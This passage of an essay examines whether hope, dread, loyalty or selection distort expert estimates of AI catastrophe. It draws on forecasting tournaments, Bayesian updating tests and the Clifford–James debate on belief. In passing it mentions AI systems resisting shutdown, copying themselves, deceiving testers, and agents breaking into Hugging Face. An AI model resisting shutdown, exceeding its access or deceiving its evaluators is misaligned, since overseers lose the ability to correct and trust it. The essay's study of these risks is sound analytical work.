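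Individual estimates varied far more than these medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. That range spans 13.3 in log-odds, or about 19 doublings of the odds. No experiment on hope, dread or assigned roles has produced an effect nearly that large.

Few forecasters changed their minds after months of discussion, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Loyalty to their side could explain this, but so could a general tendency to revise beliefs too little, which belief-updating studies have found in people with no stake in the answer.

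### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of that progress.

| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
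|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be. They still favour the specialists' view of AI progress. The specialists had given the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the other group had, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally should have trusted the specialists 3.7 times as much after that result alone.

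By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in clean technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity sold for $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

Wishful thinking could explain part of this pattern. People who feared AI and welcomed clean energy would underestimate progress in AI and overestimate it in clean energy, as the forecasters did. Dread would have led them to overestimate AI progress instead. But wishful thinking doesn't easily explain the difference between the groups. The AI specialists saw more danger in AI than the superforecasters did, so they had more reason to hope for slow progress, yet they underestimated it less.

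All these results fit a simpler pattern, in which the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made the specialists more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate on the climate questions about hydrogen and carbon capture. Specialists could expect faster change because they take pride in their field or because they know its most promising projects well. The superforecasters' caution fits their professional habit of expecting little change.

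Such caution could also explain part of the disagreement about extinction. Specialists gave the Olympiad result four times the odds that superforecasters did, and gave extinction from AI eight times the odds. If superforecasters were equally cautious on both questions, their caution would account for about two-thirds of the gap on extinction, measured in log-odds. But a low estimate of extinction can rest on many things besides an expectation of slow progress, such as a belief that killing every human is hard.

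Across the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so the most direct test of whose forecasts deserve trust was inconclusive. If fear or hope had impaired one side's general judgment, that side should have scored worse, and neither did. Motives might still distort forecasts of extinction without affecting forecasts of hydrogen prices. The resolved questions covered a wide range of subjects, and the groups differed little in skill. Individual participants in both groups did worse than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

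Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a later survey in which three-quarters of participants gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many participants were early in their careers and had views common in the AI safety community. If fear had distorted their forecasts, they should have overestimated AI progress in 2025, but their median forecasts on tests of AI's ability to do AI research were mostly accurate. One year of accurate forecasts doesn't show that they are right about extinction, but it is evidence against the idea that they exaggerate everything about AI.

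### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk of AI catastrophe, and it published the results in 2024. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried specialists whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the institute chose people for their disagreement, the difference between the two groups' forecasts does not measure how much experts in general disagree.

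Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. They read background material, wrote to each other and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
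|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

In log-odds, the sceptics moved almost two-thirds as far as the worried side (0.18 against 0.29), though in percentage points only the worried side seems to have moved. The gap between the medians shrank by about 8%, from 5.8 to 5.3 in log-odds, and even that small change was partly due to outside events. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. A person following the evidence might well expect such attention to lead to better precautions, whereas dread alone would hardly make someone calmer as alarm spread to others.

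The disagreement persisted even though each side could summarise the other's arguments well. It also depended little on events due soon. The institute asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

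Another informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds by 2030. Loyalty could explain this, since agreeing with friends protects one's place among them. The institute thinks it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people whose judgment they trust as a sign that those people had learned something. Either motive would lead a forecaster to give the same answer, so the study could not separate them.

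The sceptics also started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and they were more willing to follow an argument through several steps. A person could hold either view without wanting any particular answer about AI.

Simple wishful thinking does not describe the sceptics, who put a 90% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, slightly more than the worried group's 88%. Many found their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe disturbingly high. One said that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

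The two sides gave similar estimates of the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in human well-being. The median was 30% among sceptics and 40% among worried participants, a gap of only 0.4 in log-odds. The similarity comes partly from the wider range of outcomes and partly from timing. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

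A subtler kind of hope could produce this pattern, because it is comforting to believe that a danger is real but will arrive after one's death. The pattern would also follow from the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly.

### Predictions that fall within a lifetime

Researchers have tested a related suspicion about optimists. Some people hope that advanced AI will cure ageing or let them live on in a computer, and critics suspected that they predict it will arrive just before they would otherwise die. The writer Kevin Kelly called this pattern the Maes-Garreau law. If the critics are right, forecasts should cluster shortly before each forecaster's expected death, and older people should predict earlier dates than younger ones.

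In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. They collected 95 predictions and, where they knew the forecaster's age, compared the predicted date with the year that person could expect to die. Only 12 predictions, or 22% of those they could test, fell within five years of that year. If predictions were spread evenly over about 45 years, a ten-year window would contain the same share, so there was no sign of clustering around the forecasters' expected deaths.

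They did find that more than a third of forecasters predicted human-level AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they made the prediction. A forecast at that distance is exciting enough to attract attention and remote enough that nobody will soon prove it wrong. People may also place any technology that far ahead if it seems possible but they do not yet know how to build it.

The test covered predictions of when AI would arrive, not when it would cause a catastrophe, and the predictions came from people who had chosen to publish a date. A similar test could still be applied to the sceptics of 2023. If they were putting the danger off until after their own deaths, younger sceptics should have chosen later dates than older ones. A date of 2450 is also much later than they would need for this, since nearly all adults alive in 2023 will have died by 2100.

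## Telling motive apart from different evidence

The sceptics' date of 2450 could reflect either hope or an honest belief that the world changes slowly. Any estimate of AI catastrophe raises the same difficulty, which is easiest to see by writing the estimate as a sum in log-odds:

report = prior + evidence + motive + wording + noise

The prior is what the forecaster believed before looking at AI, perhaps based on how rarely new technologies have caused mass death. Evidence is the shift caused by what they have learned since, including any honest mistakes in weighing it. Motive is the further shift caused by wanting a particular answer. Wording is the effect of how the question is phrased. Noise is whatever else makes the same person answer 8% on Monday and 12% on Thursday.

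A survey records only the total. The three experts in the table below all report 20%, but a wish influenced only one of them. The table leaves out wording and noise. It uses odds, so the terms multiply instead of adding.

| | Prior odds | Evidence multiplies them by | Motive multiplies them by | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who found strong evidence | 1 to 24 | 6 | 1 | 1 to 4 (20%) |
| Expert with a motive | 1 to 24 | 2 | 3 | 1 to 4 (20%) |
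| Expert who started out worried | 1 to 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 4 (20%) |

Researchers can measure two of the terms fairly easily. AI Impacts estimated an effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, and asking the same people twice would show how noisy their answers are. The other three are harder to separate, partly because a motive can change which evidence someone looks for. The true size of a motive's effect is the difference between what a person reports and what that person would have reported without the motive, which nobody can observe.

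One person's motive can also distort another person's evidence. If hopeful engineers publish only their reassuring test results, even a reader who weighs those results fairly will end up too calm. Likewise, a fair reader whose friends pass on only the alarming results will end up too worried.

### Rational readers who disagree about a study

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that when people praise research that suits them and fault research that doesn't, it is often unsafe to infer bias, even in a randomised experiment. They criticise two standard designs. In one, people read about identical methods that lead to either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, as in Kahan's study of gun control. In the other, people read identical information endorsed by either their own side or the opposing one. Random assignment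 doesn't isolate the effect of motive in these designs, because a welcome conclusion is usually also one that the reader already thought likely.

A reader's prior can affect how they rate a study without any wish being involved. Suppose a laboratory reports that a new model is safe. A sound study always gets the right answer, while an unsound one is equally likely to report "safe" or "dangerous". Two readers both start by giving the study an even chance of being sound, but one is 90% sure that the model is safe and the other only 10% sure. If h is a reader's prior probability that the model is safe, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the study is sound, now that its result is known, as

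0.5h / (0.5h + 0.25)

Suppose an optimist who thinks a model is 90% likely to be safe and a pessimist who thinks it is 10% likely both read a study reporting that it is safe. Before seeing the result, each gives the study a 50% chance of being sound. They assume that a sound study is always right and that an unsound one is equally likely to report safety or danger. After seeing the result, the optimist gives the study a 64% chance of being sound, and the pessimist 17%. If the study had reported danger, these figures would be reversed. An experimenter who asked for ratings would therefore see each reader rate research higher when it supports their view. Yet both triple their odds that the model is safe, which moves the optimist from 90% to 96% and the pessimist from 10% to 25%.

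How people rate evidence can thus be a poor guide to how much it changes their beliefs. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) gives an example from an experiment that Ziva Kunda published in 1987. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking coffee to a disease in women, but they still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

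In their first study, Tappin and colleagues measured beliefs directly by asking 501 Americans how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be right two times in three. Seeing TRUE should therefore double a person's odds that the statement is true, and seeing FALSE should halve them, so someone at 20% who sees TRUE should move to 33%. Across this study and a second one, people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the correct figure, and there was little evidence that analytic thinking made political bias worse.

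No one can run quite the same test on AI catastrophe, because nobody knows how reliable the signals are. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one expert might have thought the event ten times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that wasn't, and another only slightly more likely. Without an agreed figure, an observer cannot say whether either expert reacted too much or too little.

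Studying people who expect an outcome they don't want can help separate the effect of motive from that of different evidence. PsyPost describes an experiment in which some supporters of Donald Trump expected Hillary Clinton to win the American presidency, and some of Clinton's supporters expected Trump to. Most of them gave no extra weight to polls that confirmed what they expected. People changed their beliefs most when a poll favoured the candidate they wanted.

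Worried AI experts are in a similar position, since nearly all of them hope to be wrong. They would give reassuring news too much weight if hope distorts their judgment, and too little if loyalty to worried colleagues distorts it. The test works less well for sceptics, because good news about AI matches both what they want and what they expect.

The critique shows that motive is hard to detect, but leaves open how common it is. A wish may also have shaped a person's prior before any experiment began. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, consider this kind of motive nearly impossible to detect, because the person then responds to new information exactly as someone with an honestly formed prior would. They find it less troubling in the long run, since people with different priors should converge as evidence accumulates. That is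 less reassuring for AI catastrophe, because the decisive evidence may arrive too late to use.

### Who chooses which job

Selection can create differences between groups of experts even if no one's job affects what they believe. Imagine 1,000 computer science graduates, of whom 200 put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% and 800 put it at 1%. Of the 200 worried graduates, 50% go into safety research and 10% join product teams. Of the other 800, 1% go into safety research and 40% join product teams.

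| | Worried | Not worried | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 100 | 8 | 20% |
| Product teams | 20 | 320 | 1% |

The two medians differ by a factor of about 25 in odds, although no one has changed their mind since graduating. A survey would produce the same figures if all the graduates had started with identical views and then adopted their employers' views. Selection continues after people are hired. When a worried employee resigns, as Coxon did, the average worry at the company falls even if no one who remains changes their mind.

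People may also reach different views because they differ in what they count as a good argument. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggested that machine-learning researchers differ mainly in how far they trust abstract theory when there is little direct evidence. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues saw a similar divide between their worried and sceptical participants. One reader of their results proposed testing for bias by checking whether worried people trust long theoretical arguments on most subjects, which would be consistent even if mistaken, or only about AI, which could mean they are making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to. One could test sceptics in a similar way by checking whether they demand direct evidence before believing pleasant predictions.

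In an online discussion, people argued about selection and motive in the gap between specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. One participant accepted that perhaps only people who put the risk above 1% become safety researchers, but added that forecasters who reached the same view might have left forecasting to join them. This participant was also baffled by talk of huge incentives to exaggerate, because someone who wanted to be rich and famous would have many better options than safety research. Another replied that safety researchers' job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high. A third doubted the point about job security, because people with those skills can easily find other work.

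The most useful objection was that motivated reasoning is too easy to vary as an explanation. One could equally say that AI developers play down the risk to protect their profits and status, or accuse people who study nuclear war or climate change of motivated reasoning. An explanation that would fit equally well if the estimates were reversed gives no reason to believe one side over the other. The participant who made this point still thought that motivated reasoning might explain part of the gap, but wanted further evidence.

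But the stakes can be unequal. Another reader of Rosenberg and colleagues' results argued that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters would lose little by raising their risk estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. That would make a motive more likely on the worried side, but it would not show how much the motive changed anyone's estimate. Superforecasters also have a reputation for sober judgment to protect.

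### How much a motive would have to explain

Researchers can estimate how strong a motive would need to be to explain a disagreement, even without measuring it. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the worried participants' final median probability of catastrophe was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. As odds, these are 0.25 and about 0.0012, a ratio of about 208. Suppose that dread or loyalty had trebled the worried group's odds, and that hope or loyalty had cut the sceptics' odds to a third. Together, these biases would explain a factor of 9. Without them, the medians would be 7.7% and 0.36%, and the odds would still differ by a factor of about 23.

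| Each side's odds are off by a factor of | Factor explained | Share of the gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 1.35 | 6% |
| 2 | 4 | 26% |
| 3 | 9 | 41% |
| 14.4 | 208 | 100% |

The top row corresponds roughly to the debaters who had just been assigned a side. Tripling is a much larger change, and motive could explain everything only if each group were wrong by a factor of more than 14.

This calculation may understate the effect of motive, because the experiments measured bias in single judgments and a forecast of catastrophe can involve several. Suppose that a catastrophe requires four steps and that the evidence gives each a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened. The probability of catastrophe is then about 6%. Someone whose fear doubles the odds at every step will put each at two-thirds and arrive at 20%, while someone whose hope halves the odds will put each at one-third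 and arrive at 1.2%. The odds implied by those two forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 20, compared with 4 for a single judgment. But if the bias at each step is only as large as the debaters', the final odds differ by a factor of 1.9, which is about 12% of the gap in log-odds.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their disagreement, which also tends to select people whose motives and random errors push them further apart. Motive may therefore account for a larger share of this gap than of the disagreement among experts in general. Even so, most of the 208-fold difference probably comes from priors and evidence, unless motives affect judgment far more over a career than they have in any experiment.

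### Tests that could separate the causes

Surveying the same people before and after they change jobs would remove much of the effect of selection, because the beliefs they already held affect both answers. Suppose an engineer's estimate falls from 10% to 5% in the year after joining an AI company, while the estimates of similar engineers who stayed at universities fall from 10% to 8%. In log-odds, the first engineer's estimate fell by 0.75 and the others' by 0.25, so joining the company is associated with a further fall of 0.5. A panel that questions the same experts repeatedly could collect such data if it also recorded where they worked.

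A shift in someone's risk estimates after a job change might still have a cause other than motive. People sometimes change jobs because they have already begun to change their minds, and a new employee at an AI company learns things that outsiders don't know. Job changes that depend partly on luck would give better evidence. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a safety fellowship with those who narrowly missed it, or study staff whose small start-up was bought by a large AI company. They could also ask about dangers in which the employer has no stake, such as natural pandemics, since a general change in outlook should affect those answers too.

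Researchers could randomly assign experts to give their estimates either under their own names or anonymously. Comparing the two groups would show whether experts change their answers in public, which would test Coxon's claim that senior staff are more frightened than they sound. It would miss bias in what experts sincerely believe, which seems to be the more important kind in politics. *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) reports research finding that Republicans and Democrats mostly believe the inaccurate claims they endorse in surveys.

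Random assignment to a side, which experimenters have used with debaters and forensic experts, removes selection. Little and Nunnari had participants argue for or against real American ballot proposals and, as in Babcock's mock lawsuits, varied whether they learned their side before or after reading the evidence. The order in which information arrives should not change a rational person's final belief, because adding the same log-odds in a different order gives the same sum. Yet participants arguing in favour were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for the proposal when they learned their side afterwards, and nearly 12% more likely when they knew it from the start.

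In an earlier experiment with 1,500 participants, Little and Nunnari varied which party's politicians endorsed a proposal instead of asking anyone to argue. The endorsements influenced people strongly, but no more when they came before the other information than after it. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may distort judgment more than belonging to a party does. If that holds for AI, people who campaign for or against restrictions would be more prone to the bias than colleagues with the same employer who don't campaign. Researchers could test this by giving experts a file of evidence about AI risk and randomizing whether they learn which side they will have to defend before or after they read it.

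A cleverer method removes the effect of priors without assigning anyone a side. Little and Nunnari describe an experiment in which Michael Thaler asked people for their median guess about a quantity, then sent them a message, which might be unreliable, saying that the true figure was higher or lower. By definition, people think the truth is equally likely to lie above or below their median, so they should find "higher" and "lower" equally believable. But participants tended to trust messages that moved them towards what they wanted to believe. Researchers could adapt the experiment to AI by asking experts what share of last year's safety tests a certain model had failed. Experts who trusted "lower" more than "higher" would be showing hope, and the reverse would point to dread or to a stake in being right about the danger.

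Experts can also say in advance how they would respond to new evidence. In research by Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton, which Little and Nunnari summarise, people changed their minds less when they received information as fact than when they considered it as a hypothetical, especially if it was unfavourable. The participants in the adversarial collaboration have already said how events before 2030 would affect their estimates. Anyone who then reacts much less to bad news than they said they would, or ignores good news, will need to explain why.

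### Beliefs that move too much

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) propose a test of rationality that doesn't require knowing how strong the evidence was. It starts from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be growing more certain. They measure a belief's movement as the sum of its squared changes. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability a person assigns to an event, so uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

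The proof takes a few lines. If a belief moves from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2p)(q − p)

A rational person's expected future belief equals their current belief, because if the two differed, they should revise the current one now. The average of q − p is therefore zero, and so is the average of the whole expression.

Suppose an expert's estimate of AI catastrophe rises from 5% to 20% after an alarming incident, then falls to 10%. The movement is 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.0325. Uncertainty, p(1 − p), has risen from 0.0475 to 0.09, so its reduction is −0.0425. Movement exceeds this reduction by 0.075, and the expert appears to have changed their mind a great deal while becoming less sure.

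But a perfectly rational person could follow this path. Suppose someone whose estimate is 5% is about to learn whether a dangerous kind of AI is possible. There is a three-in-four chance that it isn't, which would lower the estimate to zero, and a one-in-four chance that it is, which would raise it to 20%. If it is possible, a further discovery will move the estimate to 10% or 30% with equal probability.

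| Path | Probability | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 0% | 3/4 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | −0.045 |
| 5%, 20%, 10% | 1/8 | 0.0325 | −0.0425 | 0.075 |
| 5%, 20%, 30% | 1/8 | 0.0325 | −0.1625 | 0.195 |
| Average | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The expert who went from 5% to 20% to 10% may simply have been on one of the less likely paths. A single path can count against someone only if it is extreme. For a belief that starts at 5% and ends in certainty, expected total movement is 0.0475. Because movement is never negative, the chance that it reaches 0.95, twenty times the expected total, is at most one in twenty. The expert's total was 0.0325, far below 0.95.

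The test becomes useful with many forecasts. In a 2019 manuscript of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and those whose beliefs moved too much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 92 paths like the expert's. Those paths should also be independent, and they wouldn't be if a hundred AI experts all raised their estimates in response to the same incident.

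Failing the test would not show that someone had a motive either. Augenblick and Rabin show that people's beliefs move too much if they overreact to news or neglect what they knew before, and too little if they underreact or favour evidence for their existing view. People can make all of these errors without wanting a particular conclusion to be true. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that a modified test that looks for drift towards a particular value would be better at detecting motivated beliefs, but the researcher would have to know in advance which value the person was drawn to.

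### Worry that one can see coming

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, applied similar reasoning to his own estimates in a 2023 essay on predictable updating. He noticed that people often become much more worried about AI when a better model comes out, even if they expected the improvement. If they could foresee the improvement, they should have included the worry in their earlier estimates.

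Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Someone in this position who says 10% because the future model doesn't yet feel real is being inconsistent.

He had made this kind of mistake himself. In an earlier report he estimated a 5% chance of doom by 2070 and a 65% chance that AI systems advanced enough to cause it would exist by then. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk of about 8% once such systems exist. He realised that he expected to be far more frightened when he faced them than an 8% risk would warrant, and decided that 5% was too low.

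Rational people can still predict which way their estimates will change. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be an all-clear sign a mile downstream. The passengers will most likely find no sign, and their risk will rise to 10%, although they will probably survive. Similarly, a sceptic who expects powerful AI to arrive and prove harmless could expect to worry somewhat more before worrying less.

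Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their estimate will one day be x times as high. If someone at 1% had more than a one-in-ten chance of reaching 10%, their expected future estimate would be above 1% even if it fell to zero in every other case. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration finished at 0.12%. A rise to 10% would be an 83-fold increase, so in 2023 that sceptic should have given it no more than a 1.2% chance of ever happening. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% should see no more than a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

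Breaking these limits is a sign of error, but the error may not be wishful thinking. Carlsmith blames his own error on a failure to imagine the danger concretely. The later, more frightened estimate isn't always better, either. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, and is right not to raise their estimate in advance.

He also criticises some worried people for counting evidence only when it supports their worry. He once overheard someone say, roughly, that they would accept empirical evidence as grounds for concern but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. Someone who would raise their estimate of danger after seeing a model deceive its testers must lower it, at least slightly, when a well-designed search finds no deception. A sceptic who would be reassured by that result must likewise be willing to become more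 worried when testers do find deception.

### What follows if a motive is found

Even if one of these tests showed that fear had inflated a prominent researcher's estimate, that would not show that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but chemists accept this one because experiments support it.

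Motives matter more when people rely on an expert's word. Suppose a researcher would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 30% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning should triple a listener's odds that the danger is serious, raising their probability from 5% to about 14%. If the listener then learns that the researcher would have issued the warning 90% of the time in either case, the warning carries no information and the listener should return to 5%. They should not go lower, because a warning that would have come anyway is not evidence of safety. The same reasoning applies to an executive's assurance that all is well.

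Testimony can be more persuasive when it goes against the speaker's motives. A warning means more from someone known to have had strong reasons to stay calm. For AI company employees who own shares, it is often unclear which conclusion their motives favor.

It is legitimate to discredit a belief by explaining its origin to the extent that the belief depends on that origin. This works best against estimates given without reasoning, such as those like Hinton's own, which he says rest on gut feelings. If a person would have felt the same whether or not the danger was real, the feeling is worthless as evidence. Explaining origins works much less well against the argument that AI systems with a wide range of goals would tend to resist being shut down, because anyone can examine its premises and test whether AI systems behave this way, whatever its inventors hoped or feared.

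Many arguments about AI fall between these extremes. A reader can check each step of a long argument for doom or safety, yet still depend on the author's judgment about how plausible the steps are and which objections to mention. Evidence of a motive is then a good reason to look for what the author left out, but it doesn't justify skipping the argument. Critics who dismiss an argument because of its author's motive have to accept the same treatment for their own side.

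## Whether the benefits of optimism can justify believing it

Evidentialism is the view that only evidence can be a reason for or against a belief. On this view, it is plainly a fault if a wish lowers an expert's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. Pragmatism about belief is the view that the practical benefits of a belief can also be reasons to hold it. A pragmatist could accept all the experimental findings on wishful thinking and still ask what is wrong with it if the optimist sleeps better, works harder and harms nobody.

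### The shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief*, the English mathematician William Clifford (1877) describes a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner suspects that the ship needs an expensive overhaul, and the doubt makes him unhappy. He puts the doubt aside by reminding himself that the ship has come home safely from many voyages and by trusting in Providence. He watches it leave without worry. The ship later sinks, and he collects the insurance.

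Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths. The owner was sincere, but he had no right to his belief because he had reached it by stifling his doubts. Clifford thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because his guilt depends on how he came by the belief, not on whether it was true. Clifford's general rule is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

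Clifford condemns the owner for his belief as well as for sending the ship. One might object that only sending her was wrong, since the owner could have felt certain of her and still had her inspected. Clifford agrees that he had a duty to inspect, but argues that people who already hold a belief, or want to, cannot investigate it as fairly as people in doubt. He adds that beliefs shape a person's later beliefs and spread to others, and that each time people believe something without good reason, they weaken the habit of testing what they hear.

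Forecasters give probabilities, so they need a version of the rule that covers degrees of belief. Jackman's *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe* describes evidentialism as the view that people should believe things as strongly as their evidence warrants. If the owner's evidence supports a 10% chance of sinking, he is wrong to put it at 1% or at 40%. He can still act when his evidence is thin. Clifford thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities before they are entitled to believe, partly because acting produces more evidence.

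Clifford's second example is about alarm. Agitators on an island sincerely accuse a religious group of stealing children to teach them its doctrines. A commission finds the group innocent, using evidence the agitators could easily have obtained. Clifford condemns the agitators as he condemns the shipowner, and would do so even if the charges had been true. By his standard, a campaigner who predicts extinction without examining the evidence is as much at fault as an executive who avoids looking for danger.

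### James's conditions

The American philosopher William James (1896), in *The Will to Believe*, replied that Clifford's rule expresses a passion, the fear of being duped. People want to believe truths and to avoid errors, and these aims can conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no errors but misses every truth, and James saw no proof that this is better than risking error. He argued that people may let their passions decide what they believe when evidence cannot settle the matter and the choice is live, forced and momentous.

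| Condition | What James means | Forecasts of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Each alternative seems a real possibility to the person choosing | Met for most experts, but probably not for one at 99.99% |
| Forced | The person cannot avoid choosing | Not met for beliefs, though often met for decisions |
| Momentous | The chance is unique, the stakes are high and the choice is irreversible | Met for society, less clearly for one person's private estimate |
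| Beyond evidence | Intellect alone cannot decide | Evidence is incomplete, but it does bear on the answer |

Forecasts most clearly fail the second condition, that the choice be forced. An expert asked about AI catastrophe can say 5% or 30%, give a range or decline to answer. James argued that leaving a question open is itself a choice, with the same risk of losing the truth as answering yes or no. But he was writing about religion, where he thought a doubter loses the benefits of faith as surely as an unbeliever does. A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is better placed than James's doubter, because they can support every precaution that is worthwhile at that probability.

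Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% because they have no idea has still made an alarming claim. To suspend judgment, they would have to give a very wide range or no number at all.

Decisions about AI are often unavoidable. A government that waits for better evidence, for example, allows development to continue in the meantime. But it doesn't have to settle whether a catastrophe will happen before it acts. It can act on a probability, as Clifford recommended.

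James's argument has more force if the evidence leaves a range of estimates open. Suppose a careful reader could defend any estimate from 1% to 20% but has to give a survey a single number. The evidence doesn't favor 2% over 15%, so the reader may have to choose by temperament. A hopeful reader could then choose a low number within the range and a fearful reader a high one, but neither hope nor fear would justify a number outside it. An adviser who can report the whole range doesn't have to choose by temperament.

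James might not have applied his argument to forecasts. He wrote that on questions about nature people are "recorders, not makers, of the truth", and should stay sceptical until the evidence comes in. He made an exception for cases where believing something helps to make it true, which could include some beliefs about whether people can control AI. He also asked why "dupery through hope" should be worse than "dupery through fear". For AI, the answer depends on whether, in a given decision, missing a danger would do more harm than taking a needless precaution.

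### The modern case for pragmatism

Some modern pragmatists drop James's conditions. Rinard argues in *Equal Treatment for Belief* that people should decide what to believe the same way they decide what to do. In *No Exception for Belief*, Rinard (2017) compares believing something to wearing a raincoat. If wearing one is rational exactly when it has the highest expected value, the same should be true of holding a belief.

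Under Equal Treatment, evidence that something is true is still usually a reason to believe it, because true beliefs usually help people get what they want. Rinard disagrees with evidentialists about unusual cases, such as a patient who is much more likely to recover if she believes, against the evidence, that she will. An evidentialist has to advise this patient to be pessimistic, and Rinard thinks that advice is wrong.

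Evidentialists often answer that the patient should *get herself* to believe she will recover, perhaps by taking a pill, although she should not believe it. Rinard objects that nobody can follow both instructions. Others say that she should try to believe it but still should not believe it. Rinard replies with a story of two groups of trapped miners. A billionaire will rescue each group only if its captain believes that the number of stars is even, and neither captain has evidence either way. Both try to believe it, but only one succeeds, and the other's men die. On this view, the captain who failed did everything right, and the one who saved his men did something wrong.

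In a 2017 defence of practical reasons for belief, Stephanie Leary argued that evidentialists, who accept that benefits can be reasons for action, must explain why benefits cannot also be reasons for belief. She argued that if they answer that truth is the standard of correct belief, they must still explain why that standard excludes benefits. Another common explanation is that people cannot believe things for practical reasons, but Leary argued that they can.

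Leary points out in *Epistemic Reasons for Action* that evidential reasons matter a great deal to what people ought to believe but very little to what they ought to do. Pragmatists who accept both practical and evidential reasons for belief need to explain this difference. They also need a way to weigh the two kinds of reasons against each other. It is hard to say, for instance, how much peace of mind would justify ignoring evidence that doubles the odds of catastrophe.

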